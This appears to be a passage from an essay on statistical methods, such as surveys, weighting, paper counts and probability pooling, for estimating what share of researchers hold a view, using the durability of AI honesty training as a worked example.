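Frame error arises when the sampling frame leaves out people whose views differ from those of the people on it. The Durham team invited only scientists at academic institutions with public email addresses, so scientists in industry could not take part. That probably matters little for the cause of COVID-19, but it could matter a great deal in alignment, where many researchers work for AI companies. Suppose a frame misses 30% of the specialists on honesty training, and the share who expect the honesty to wear away is 20 percentage points lower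 among those it misses than among those it includes. Even if everyone on the list replies, the survey overstates the share of specialists who hold that view by 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points.

Michael and colleagues defined their target population precisely but recruited openly, through a mailing list, Twitter, Slack channels, personal emails, and flyers and stickers at a conference. 37% of respondents came through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people from the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

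Among invited people, the nonresponse bias equals the fraction who did not answer multiplied by the difference in views between those who answered and those who did not. The Durham results give some reason to doubt the argument that respondents are the better population to match because most nonrespondents have no opinion. Health scientists had the lowest response rate of any field, at 28%, and Vickers and colleagues attributed this to clinical work and too many surveys, not to a lack of views about COVID-19.

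Fear of being identified can also keep people from answering, especially in a small field. The Durham team left out any combination of field and institution with fewer than ten scientists, because if everyone in a small group voted the same way, outsiders could work out how each person voted. Many alignment teams are probably that small, and a researcher who doubts her employer's safety training has a reason not to reply.

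### How a small correlation produces a large error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that the error of any survey average is the product of three quantities. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, gives the identity, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{error} = \rho \, \sigma \, \sqrt{(1-f)/f}$$

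The error is the share of the n respondents who hold the view minus the share of the whole population of N people who hold it. On the right, f is the fraction of the population that answered, n/N. The standard deviation of opinion, σ, is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and shrinks towards zero as it approaches unanimity. The correlation across the whole population between answering the survey (R) and holding the view (G) is ρ, where R and G are each 1 for yes and 0 for no.

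This derivation requires no assumptions. The respondents' share exceeds the population's by the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)).

Suppose that 300 of 2,000 researchers answer a survey on the honesty question, that the 2,000 are evenly split on whether the honesty will wear away, and that the correlation is 0.05. The error is

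$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.85}{0.15}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.06$$

so the survey reports 56% where the truth is 50%. In terms of people, 168 of the 1,000 who hold the view replied, and 132 of the 1,000 who do not. The organisers would have no way of noticing such a small difference in willingness to reply.

To express this loss as a sample size, one can ask how large a random sample would typically be off by the same amount. An upper limit is

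$$n_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{1}{0.0025} \approx 71$$

The 300 answers are therefore worth a random sample of about 71 people at most.

A bigger survey helps only if it reaches a larger fraction of the population. If 3,000 of 20,000 researchers answered and the correlation between answering and holding the view stayed at 0.05, the error would still be 6 points, and the survey would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 71. But the usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would shrink from about 6 points to about 2, making the wrong figure look more trustworthy. Meng called this the big data paradox.

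A higher response rate reduces the error if the correlation stays the same. With an evenly split population and a correlation of 0.05, the error would be about 11 points at the NLP survey's response rate of 5% and 3.5 points at Durham's 34%.

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues describe a survey that recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 answers a week. In May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, while a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people came close to the official count. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result from India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate about first doses than one with 2,700.

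Chooi applied the identity to the 2024 American presidential election, using a survey of 60,000 adults. The average correlation between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump was only about −0.004. But because the survey reached only two to six in every 10,000 voters, depending on the state, even this small correlation made the estimates much less accurate. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22 people.

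*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues from the team behind the Facebook survey, objects that Meng's framework does not account for errors other than sampling bias. People also misread questions and misreport what they did, and a correlation calculated from the total error includes these mistakes along with the sampling bias. The reply adds that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. That is a fair defence of the survey's original purpose, since a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between months, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the actual share of researchers holding a view.

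### Weighting

The usual remedy is to count respondents from under-represented groups more heavily. In the NLP survey, 61% of American respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. Weighting Americans at 35%, their share of ACL members, would lower overall agreement from 51% to about 46%. The result would still be unreliable, because only about ten respondents worked in China, and they would have to represent 9% of the membership.

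The 2020 PhilPapers Survey was better placed to compare its respondents with everyone it invited, because it had a database of their affiliations and publications. It emailed 7,685 philosophers up to three times, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. It then reweighted the answers by speciality and by gender, which it estimated from first names. Few results moved by more than three percentage points, and the result for theism hardly moved at all. The largest change was a drop of nearly ten points in the share of philosophers who think true contradictions are impossible.

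They also checked for bias among the people who did take part. Each philosopher had to answer 50 questions, 40 that were the same for everyone and 10 chosen at random from another 60. Anyone could then continue, and 925 people answered all 100. Philosophers who volunteer for 50 extra questions may not be typical, so the organisers compared these results with the answers to the first 50 questions alone.

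Weighting works only if the people who answer within each group think like those who don't. Logicians who do not reply may disagree with those who do, and weighting by speciality will not correct for that. The PhilPapers organisers think other biases probably remain. In the election study, the researchers selected respondents to resemble American adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but the raw figures for Trump were still off by about 13 percentage points in a typical state.

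Chooi reduced that typical error to 5 points by assuming that the 2016 bias had persisted. Measuring that bias required the actual 2016 vote count, and nobody takes a full count of a field's views on an open research question.

Weighting also leaves room for judgement. In 2016 the journalist Nate Cohn gave the same raw data from a Florida poll to four other pollsters. Their results ranged from a four-point lead for Hillary Clinton to a one-point lead for Donald Trump.

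### Following up the people who did not reply

A more reliable remedy is to pick some of the nonrespondents at random and keep contacting them until they answer. In the example of 2,000 researchers, 1,700 did not reply, and 832 of those (49%) think the honesty will wear away. If the organisers pick 100 of the 1,700, persuade them all to reply, and find that about 49 hold the view, the combined estimate is 0.15 × 56% + 0.85 × 49%, or about 50%. This removes the bias, but a follow-up of only 100 people leaves a margin of error of about 8 points. If many of the 100 still refuse, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

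An easier check is to compare early and late replies, assuming that people who need a reminder are more like those who never answer. In the Durham survey, agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 answers and 93.2% at the end, so about 89% of the last 2,302 respondents agreed. Agreement also fell by about two points during the 2024 survey of astrobiologists. If the scientists who never replied to the Durham team thought like the late respondents, agreement among all 20,085 scientists would be about 91%. The correction is small, but it depends on a guess about the two-thirds who never replied.

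### Admitting what the survey cannot show

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski prefer to treat the views of nonrespondents as unknown. Chooi notes that their approach turned a poll's reported error of about 3% into one of about 49%. In the honesty example, 168 of the 2,000 researchers are known to hold the view, and the 1,700 who didn't answer could all hold it or all reject it, so the true share is between 8.4% and 93.4%.

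Those bounds are too wide for tuning a model, but a developer can narrow them with an explicit assumption. If the share among nonrespondents is within 10 points of the 56% among respondents, the share in the whole population is between 47.5% and 64.5%. An assistant that states a distribution can include this range and the assumption behind it, but if the assistant samples its answers, the developer has to choose a single figure.

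### Wording and forced choices

Changing the wording can change a survey's result more than a moderate nonresponse bias would. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research organisation, 78% of respondents agreed with the original statement about COVID-19. About six months later the Durham team ran the survey again with a Spanish sentence meaning "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus", and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that "beyond reasonable doubt" may have felt awkward to Argentine scientists. Some may also have thought that the coordinator, who had introduced herself as a philosopher, was testing their philosophical subtlety.

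Different people may have answered the second time, but a 21-point difference is hard to explain that way. On the honesty question, changing the wording from "will wear away" to "will probably wear away" or "could wear away" might easily produce differences just as large.

The results also depend on which answers the survey offered. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to work out their own views. Respondents could still say that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer, but the published percentages exclude these replies.

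Suppose the specialists who split 70/20/10 on the honesty question had been given the same format. If the 10% who think it is too early to say had divided evenly between the two sides, the result would have been 75/25. If they had declined to answer, it would have been about 78/22. A model tuned to either result would never give "too early to say" as an answer.

Excluding some respondents can also change a figure substantially. In the PhilPapers Survey, 418 philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They were 39% of those who answered the question but 23% of everyone who completed the survey, because two in five skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue. Both percentages are correct, so a developer has to decide whether to count people who don't know a problem among those whose views on it the model should match.

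The order of questions occasionally affects answers as well. The organisers asked philosophers whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. The share who would divert it differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already answered a similar question about pushing a man off a footbridge. Such effects seem to be rare, since the organisers checked every pair of questions and found only one other that stood out clearly from chance.

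### How long a result lasts

In philosophy, a survey can stay useful for years. At comparable departments, the share of theists fell from 14.6% in 2009 to 12.5% in 2020, and most other answers moved by less than five percentage points.

The NLP results have probably gone out of date much faster. Michael and colleagues closed their survey in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several of their statements concerned what larger language models would be able to do. Respondents have since seen much more evidence on those questions. The population has changed too, because many people who now publish in NLP had not written two papers by 2022. A developer who tuned an assistant to the 17% figure for scaling would be matching the views NLP researchers held in 2022.

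A survey question about honesty training can go out of date. By the time the organisers have designed the survey, collected the answers and published them, researchers may be working with a newer model that was trained differently.

Short surveys are easier to repeat. Only 0.3% of the scientists in the first Durham survey opted out of future ones, although repeating a survey may bring in fewer answers. At CONICET, the first email brought in 165 answers in 2023 and the email for the repeat brought in 143, partly because the address list was a year old. Between surveys, an assistant that states the distribution can include the date, wording and response rate with its figures. A researcher who receives a single answer sampled from the distribution sees none of these details and may mistake an opinion from 2022 for a current one.

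## The published literature

Surveys don't cover most of the narrow questions about honesty training, but published papers bear on many of them. A developer could read those papers, count how many support each answer, and tune the assistant to the result. The assistant would then match the researchers who have published on these questions, with their views inferred from their papers.

Papers have several advantages over survey answers. A respondent can tick a box in ten seconds, but researchers have usually worked on a paper's question for months, and referees have usually read the argument before a journal prints it. Anyone who doubts the developer's count can look up the same papers and repeat it. Counting papers also gives more weight to people who have done more of the work, so a researcher who has tested five honesty-trained models and published each test counts five times, while someone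 with only an opinion about them isn't counted. The developer also doesn't have to decide who is a specialist, because the count includes anyone who has published a relevant test, much as Collins's core set does.

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's editors use the literature in roughly this way. Its neutrality policy requires an article to represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors generally leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. An article on honesty training written under this policy would resemble a stated distribution of views without the percentages.

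Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, objects to its present policy and contrasts it with his 2002 draft, which told editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and not to imply that any one was correct. His draft is closer to Overton pluralism than the present policy is.

Wikipedia's current policy governs how much space a view gets. A separate guideline lets editors write that most scientists hold a view only if a reliable source says so directly. An editor who finds forty papers for a claim and four against it may therefore give the claim more space, but may not conclude from the count that most researchers accept it. A developer who uses a count of papers to estimate what share of researchers hold a view makes an inference that the guideline forbids editors to make.

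### Counting climate papers

The best-known count of this kind is Cook and colleagues' *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). They searched a database of journals for papers on "global warming" or "global climate change" published between 1991 and 2011, and kept 11,944. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing the author or journal names.

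| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Took no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |
| Rejected it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Called the cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A model that matched all the abstracts would take no position in two conversations out of three. Among the abstracts that do take a position, the endorsement rate is 97.1%. At least on this question, that is almost exactly the rate Doran and Zimmerman found when they asked climate specialists directly.

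The team also asked authors to rate their own papers, this time based on the full text. Only 14% of those invited replied, but they rated 2,142 papers. The share taking no position fell to 35.5%, so many papers with no stated position in the abstract take one in the full text. Of the papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

Rating abstracts requires judgement. The two volunteers at first disagreed about the position of 33% of the abstracts, and still disagreed about 16% after a chance to revise their ratings, so a third person decided those. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) objects that the team did not test for systematic differences between raters or explain how it kept them independent. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the raters all accepted the consensus, which may have affected how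 they read unclear abstracts. Such errors hardly matter when endorsements outnumber rejections by fifty to one, but on the honesty question they could easily be as large as the gap between specialists and everyone else.

### What a silent paper means

The geologist James Powell thinks that Cook and colleagues counted the wrong thing. In *Consensus Methodology*, he argues that scientists seldom endorse their field's leading theory in print because they take it for granted. He went through hundreds of articles on plate tectonics, evolution and meteorite craters without finding one endorsement. He points out elsewhere that Cook and colleagues' method would show no measurable support for plate tectonics, because there would be no endorsements to calculate it from.

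Powell counts only articles that reject human-caused warming. He found 21,813 articles from 2019 on climate change or global warming, read the titles, and looked further into any that hinted at doubt. None rejected human-caused warming, so he put the consensus at 100%. He calls this method "incomparably better than merely asking scientists their opinion". He argues that scientists with solid evidence against a theory have every reason to publish it, and that counting articles avoids the problem of nonresponse, since most scientists ignore surveys.

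An earlier count by James Powell found that five of 24,210 papers from 2013 and 2014 rejected human-caused global warming. Skeptical Science's *James Powell is wrong about the 99.99% AGW consensus*, a reply from a co-author of the 2013 study, objects that he makes unwarranted assumptions about papers that take no position and ignores the ratings authors gave their own papers.

Powell's reading of silence as agreement is plausible for a theory that a field has long accepted, but on an open research question his method can contradict itself. Suppose 400 papers mention honesty training, of which 12 argue that the honesty wears away, 5 argue that it lasts, and 383 take no position. Powell's method would give a consensus of almost 99% that the honesty wears away, because only 5 papers reject that claim, and a consensus of 97% that it lasts, because only 12 reject that one. Powell doesn't propose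 using the method on questions like this. Leaving out the papers that take no position, as Cook and colleagues did, gives a consistent answer of 71% (12 out of 17) that the honesty wears away, but it rests on 4% of the papers.

Papers that take no position also distort measured trends in agreement. The share of climate abstracts that took no position rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year, although surveys found growing agreement among scientists over much of the same period. A developer who tracked the share of all papers endorsing a theory could see that share fall while scientists became more sure of the theory.

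### Papers are not people

Counting papers also gives the wrong share of researchers for each view when supporters of one view publish more papers per person. Suppose seven researchers hold view A and have written one paper each, while three hold view B and have written five each. Then 70% of the researchers hold view A, but only 7 of the 22 papers (32%) support it.

In general, if a share p of the people hold A, and the people who hold A and B write on average m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> papers each, the share q of papers that support A satisfies

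$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{m_A}{m_B} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, m<sub>A</sub>/m<sub>B</sub> is 1/5 and the odds among people are 7/3, so the odds among papers are 7/15. Fivefold differences in output are common in science, where the head of a large laboratory may sign more papers in one year than someone working alone signs in five years.

Someone who thinks an AI should match the published literature can reply that B's supporters deserve the extra weight because they have done more research. That is reasonable if their fifteen papers report fifteen separate experiments. It is less reasonable if they split three experiments into five papers each, or if the three of them work so closely together that their papers tend to confirm one another.

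Counting authors instead of papers removes some of the distortion. Cook and colleagues found that 97.1% of abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it. When they counted authors, the figure rose to 98.4%, because abstracts that rejected human-caused warming had two authors on average and those that endorsed it had 3.4. But this count assumes that every co-author agrees with the abstract, and the same author can be counted in more than one category. Powell notes that the climate scientist James Hansen had 16 papers classed as endorsing human-caused warming and six as taking no position, though he presumably held the same view throughout.

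### Results that nobody publishes

Journals and authors prefer studies that confirm a hypothesis, so a study that finds nothing is less likely to be published. Researchers can estimate the size of this publication bias by looking at registered reports, which journals accept or reject before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

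The 96% is implausible even without the comparison. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology experiments are notorious for low statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. If power were 50%, only about half of the studies would get positive results even if every hypothesis were true.

Unpublished studies could explain the whole gap only if almost every study that failed to support its hypothesis went unpublished. If 44 of every 100 studies support their hypothesis and all 44 are published, only about two of the other 56 can be published for 96% of published results to be positive. The gap therefore probably has other causes too. Researchers may try several analyses and report the one that works, or present a surprising result as if they had predicted it. They may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would make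 44% too low a benchmark for ordinary psychology. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found a smaller difference between studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance (64% positive) and studies whose researchers had not (79%).

Publication bias could favour either side of the honesty question. A team trying to show that further training damages honesty can publish if the honesty fails, but perhaps not if it survives. The reverse is true for a team that has invented a more durable kind of honesty training. If both kinds of team publish mainly their successes, the number of papers on each side depends on how many teams of each kind there are. Inconclusive results, which would support the answer "too early to say", then go unpublished.

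### When the method predicts the conclusion

Consciousness research shows how a literature can support several incompatible theories at once. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* estimates that about two dozen well-developed theories have at least some proposed empirical support. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron et al., 2022) covers 412 experiments whose authors had interpreted the results in light of at least one of four leading theories. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and 7% tested the predictions of more than one.

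The team then trained a program to predict which theory each experiment would support, using information about its methods but not its findings. The program was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for one that used only how common each outcome was. The most useful predictor was whether the experimenters had studied states of consciousness, such as sleep and anaesthesia, or its contents, such as whether someone notices a faint image. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration within a system, 79% were about states. Of those that supported global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a network in the brain broadcasts it widely, 73% were about contents.

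Part of the explanation may be innocent, since the theories emphasise different aspects of consciousness and their supporters might reasonably run different experiments. When the team analysed studies of states and studies of contents separately, the program did no better than chance for states and only slightly better for contents. The result is therefore weak evidence that researchers pick methods to get the answer they want. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously that the differences in method may lead to a confirmatory bias in the literature. Either way, the views of an AI that matched the papers would partly reflect how many laboratories study anaesthesia and how many study faint images.

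Relying on review articles instead of counting experiments doesn't avoid the problem, because supporters of the various theories write most of the reviews and describe the evidence very differently.

Global workspace theory leads in both the papers and surveys of researchers. It came up in 224 of the 412 experiments, more than any other theory. Respondents also found it the most promising theory in *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, which had 249 participants, and 39% chose it in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, which had about the same number. But 33% of respondents in the second survey chose a biological view, which is not among the database's four theories. A developer who treated the database as a list of the field's answers would leave that view out.

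*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports an experiment in which supporters of both theories worked with a neutral consortium to test the two against each other. The results conflicted with important predictions of each theory. The experiment is better evidence of how the theories compare than dozens of studies that set out to support one of them, but a count of papers would give it no more weight than any one of those studies.

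### Old papers keep counting

One advantage Powell lists for the literature is that peer-reviewed evidence stands even when opinions change. This is a drawback for a developer who wants an AI to match what researchers think now. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year supporting A for nine years, and then everyone is persuaded of B and the field publishes 100 papers a year supporting B instead. A year later, nobody believes A, but 90% of the papers still support it, and B will need eight more years to have as many.

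The developer can count only recent papers, but there are fewer of them. Each also still describes what its authors thought when they wrote it, perhaps a year before publication, which is a long time in alignment research.

### What a language model learns by default

Without special tuning, a language model comes closer to matching the published literature than any other population a developer might choose. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. If one answer to a question appears twice as often as another in that text, the model tends to learn that the first is more likely to come next. Before later training, the model is therefore roughly distributionally pluralistic with respect to the text. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) think this is why chatbots usually repeat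 mainstream science, which dominates the internet on technical subjects.

A model's training text overrepresents famous results, which also appear in news stories, lecture notes and thousands of blog posts, while an obscure result may appear only in an abstract. For example, a model that learned about the exoplanet K2-18b mainly from headlines would probably rate life there as far more likely than the astrobiologists in the Durham poll did.

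Developers can instead have the model search for papers when it needs them, as the automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) do. Before any of them proposes a method, four AI agents search the web for earlier work, read what they find and write summaries for the others to use. The answer then depends on which papers the agents pick.

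*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports a large study by Algaba and colleagues in which language models asked for references favoured papers that were recent, were already highly cited, appeared in prestigious venues and had short titles. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes a study of ten environmental subfields in which ChatGPT also favoured well-known papers but preferred older ones.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models from three organisations chose papers to cite from abstracts that gave no sign of how well known the papers were. The models still concentrated their citations on the same few papers and never cited many of the others, so fame is not the only cause of the concentration. Models from different organisations agreed with each other almost as much as models from the same one. Human experts who did 53 of the same tasks showed no comparable concentration, so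 the models were probably not just recognising the most relevant work. An assistant that chooses its own sources may report a narrower range of views than the literature contains, and switching to a different company's model may not help much.

### Knowing what not to read

Specialists do not give every paper equal weight either, but they have reasons that a model may lack. Collins and colleagues argue that knowing what *not* to read is an important skill for a scientist. Specialists learn which contributions to ignore through long personal contact with colleagues, but a language model has only the text. Many papers that specialists ignore look professional, because qualified scientists wrote them in the usual style.

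To demonstrate the point, two physicists on the team chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant from viXra, an online archive of physics outside the mainstream. The fine-structure constant measures the strength of electromagnetism, and no accepted theory predicts its value. The team gave each set of papers to a version of ChatGPT as its authority on the subject. The physicists asked these two fringe versions and the ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, and the experts marked the full answers out of ten for correctness.

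On the six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary version's marks averaged 7.9 and the fringe version's 1.4, with no fringe answer getting more than 2. On the fine-structure constant, the ordinary version got between 6 and 10, while the fringe version got zero from both markers on three questions. One of those was whether the constant can be expressed in terms of the Madelung constant, which describes the electrical forces in a crystal. The experts say any match between the numbers is a coincidence, but the fringe version's answer was that they are related. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who were not physicists could not have identified the errors without help.

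The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, so they weren't independent judges. But most of the questions have well-established answers, and the gap in marks is too wide for generous or harsh marking to explain. The more important limit is that the team told the fringe versions to trust the papers, so the demonstration doesn't show how often fringe papers would mislead an ordinary model that found them for itself. It does show that good scientific prose is no evidence that the model's sources are sound.

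Collins and colleagues also gave several unmodified models a trick question. They asked them to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the models flagged that a neutron star cannot be that heavy. None flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a merger because its waves would be too low in frequency. Physicists who work with the detector know this, but it rarely appears in print.

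A developer who wants to count papers therefore has to filter them first, and specialists are best able to do that. Their judgement then partly decides the result, which weakens the claim that counting papers avoids choosing whose opinion matters.

### What counts as literature in AI alignment

Alignment researchers can't define their literature with a database of journals, as climate researchers can. The reference list of *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, includes preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review), a blog post about tests of AI models, and a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites preprints, a journal article, and a research institute's web page about itself.

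Reviews differ in what they count as part of the literature. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each and arrived at 94 influential ones. All four starting papers concern ways of training models to follow human preferences or instructions, and all came at least partly from AI companies, so the method may favour work in that tradition. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) used a systematic search that found 172 papers, 85 of which met the criteria for full analysis. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) retrieved 34,190 papers, mainly from large computing conferences, and added preprints and related work. It left out conference workshops and did not list forums among its venues.

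Strict sourcing rules would exclude much of this literature. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage citing preprints and rule out most forum posts, although they make an exception for established experts whose work independent publishers have printed. Two of the four highly cited papers above, by Askell and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, are preprints from the company Anthropic.

The answer could reverse depending on which sources the developer counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 peer-reviewed papers say the honesty wears away and 20 say it lasts, that preprints and company reports split 30 to 30, and that forum posts split 60 to 15. Then 33% of the peer-reviewed papers support the view that the honesty wears away. The figure rises to 44% if she adds preprints and company reports, and to 61% if she also adds forum posts.

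There are reasons both to include and to distrust each kind of source. Only AI companies can run experiments on their most advanced models before release, but they choose which results to publish and have a commercial interest in safety training that appears to work. Forum posts can report failed experiments and doubts that no journal would print, which partly offsets publication bias. But posts are quick to write, so a few prolific people can outweigh everyone else even more easily than they can in journals.

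AI systems also increasingly write the literature. The automated researchers described above add entries to their shared survey, and later agents read those entries. If researchers use an assistant to draft papers and a developer then tunes the assistant to match those papers, some of what it matches will be its own earlier answers. The developer could avoid this by counting only papers written before such assistants were common, but the assistant would then match what the field believed several years ago.

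## The case against matching any population on empirical questions

Whether a model stays honest through a given course of training is a fact about that model, and specialists, survey respondents and published authors can all be wrong about it. A developer might therefore match none of them and have the assistant estimate the answer from the evidence. Wagner and Abend defend a similar position. They mainly study how to get trustworthy probabilities from a language model, but in the May 2026 version of their paper they also raise two objections to answering in proportion to a population's views.

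### One confident answer, and the wrong number

The first objection is that a sampled answer hides the other views. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with the flat Earth. A user who gets the minority answer also hears it with full confidence, possibly with a remark that people who disagree are brainwashed. The objection applies equally to the honesty question, where both sides are respectable, because it doesn't depend on the minority being wrong.

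Sampling also makes an assistant wrong more often than necessary, as Wagner and Abend explain with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always predicts heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who predicts heads in 60% of her guesses is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The loss is larger on the honesty question. If the share of specialists favoring each answer happened to equal the chance that it is right, an assistant that sampled from their answers would be right in 54% of conversations (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), while one that always gave the most common answer would be right in 70%.

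Their other objection is that the share of people who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true. Shares taken from ordinary text are especially unreliable, because people write about what is unusual. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A good survey corrects for this bias, but the people who answer it may be misinformed. There is no reason for a model trained on the evidence about the Earth's shape to give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of people believe in one.

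Wagner and Abend find the same confusion in research on labelled data, where several people label the same item and often disagree. The proportion of people who chose a label is not the chance that the label is correct, but some researchers call a model calibrated if its probabilities match those proportions.

The share of researchers who accept a claim can also be lower than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 100 judges are each right 60% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and they split 60 to 40 in favour of a claim. Each yes multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each no divides them by 1.5, so the 20 extra yes votes turn even odds into 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The claim is almost certainly true, although only 60% of the judges accept it. If ten such judges split six to four, the share is still 60% but the probability is only 69%.

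### Stating the probability in the answer

Wagner and Abend want the model to report a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one. They call this second-order prediction. If asked about the honesty training, the assistant might reply that there is about a 65% chance that the honesty will wear away on the named tests. It could also use words such as "probably".

Their reason concerns what training rewards. When asked for a stranger's date of birth, a model can maximize its accuracy by giving the most likely date in every conversation, even if that date has only a 30% chance of being right. How often a model gives an answer is therefore a poor guide to how confident it should be. If the question asks for a probability, the model can be both accurate and candid about its uncertainty. A model that is 60% confident in a claim has an expected Brier score of 0.24 if it states 60%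 and 0.40 if it states 100%, and lower is better. Developers can use such scores in training.

Wagner and Abend don't claim that current models do this well. They cite a 2024 study in which models' stated probabilities were often poorly calibrated, and a 2023 study in which stated probabilities were still better than those derived from the models' internal word probabilities. Both studies tested models that are now old. Listing probabilities also becomes unwieldy when the possible answers are long. Wagner and Abend regard these as faults in the models rather than in the goal, and think further training can reduce them. They suggest that an AI could use reasoning to build an explicit statistical model of the question, such as a Bayesian network, which represents how factors affect one another, and calculate the probability from that.

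An assistant that followed this advice would give all hundred researchers the same 65%. It would tell each of them that the question is open, but it would not reproduce their disagreement. It could also report the specialists' 70/20/10 split as a separate fact.

### Ten researchers who each say 60%

Suppose ten researchers each think it 60% likely that the honesty will wear away. A yes/no survey would record 100% agreement, although their average credence is 60%. Neither figure is necessarily the right probability for someone who knows everything the ten know.

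Suppose each researcher started from even odds and then ran her own experiment, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. A credence of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, so each experiment multiplied the odds by 1.5. Someone who collected all ten results would multiply even odds by 1.5 ten times:

$$1.5^{10} \approx 57.7, \qquad \frac{57.7}{57.7+1} \approx 98\%$$

If all ten had instead read about the same experiment, there would be only one factor of 1.5, and the probability would stay at 60%. Real groups usually fall between these two cases, depending on how much of their evidence overlaps.

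The starting point matters just as much. Suppose each researcher began at 80%, because earlier attempts at honesty training had usually failed, and her experiment brought her down to 60%. Her odds fell from 4 to 1.5, so each experiment multiplied them by 0.375. Ten such experiments would reduce the odds to 4 × 0.375¹⁰, a probability of about 0.02%.

| What someone calculates from the ten researchers | Result |
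|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 100% |
| Average credence | 60% |
| Pooled probability, same evidence, each began at 50% | 60% |
| Pooled probability, independent evidence, each began at 50% | 98% |
| Pooled probability, independent evidence, each began at 80% | 0.02% |

The ten gave the same answers in every row. To know which pooled figure to use, a developer would have to ask them what they believed before seeing their evidence and where that evidence came from.

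### Three ways to combine experts' probabilities

Organisers seldom have that information, so they use simpler rules. The simplest is to average everyone's probabilities. Scored by squared error, the average can't do worse than its members typically do:

$$(\bar{c}-o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-\bar{c})^2$$

The c's are the n individual credences, c̄ is their average, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last term is the variance of the credences, so the more people disagree, the more their average credence improves on their average score. If two researchers say 40% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.20 on average, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

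The same algebra applies to forecasts of quantities. When DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to predict how hard people would work at an online task, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

An average can never be more confident than its most confident member, however. Ten researchers at 60% average to 60%, even when their combined evidence justifies 98%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. One version raises the odds to a power, a:

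$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\rightarrow\; \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

If a is 2, 60% becomes 69%. For the ten researchers who began at even odds, the right value of a is 10 if their evidence is independent and 1 if they all have the same evidence. In practice, forecasters choose the value that would have worked best on past questions.

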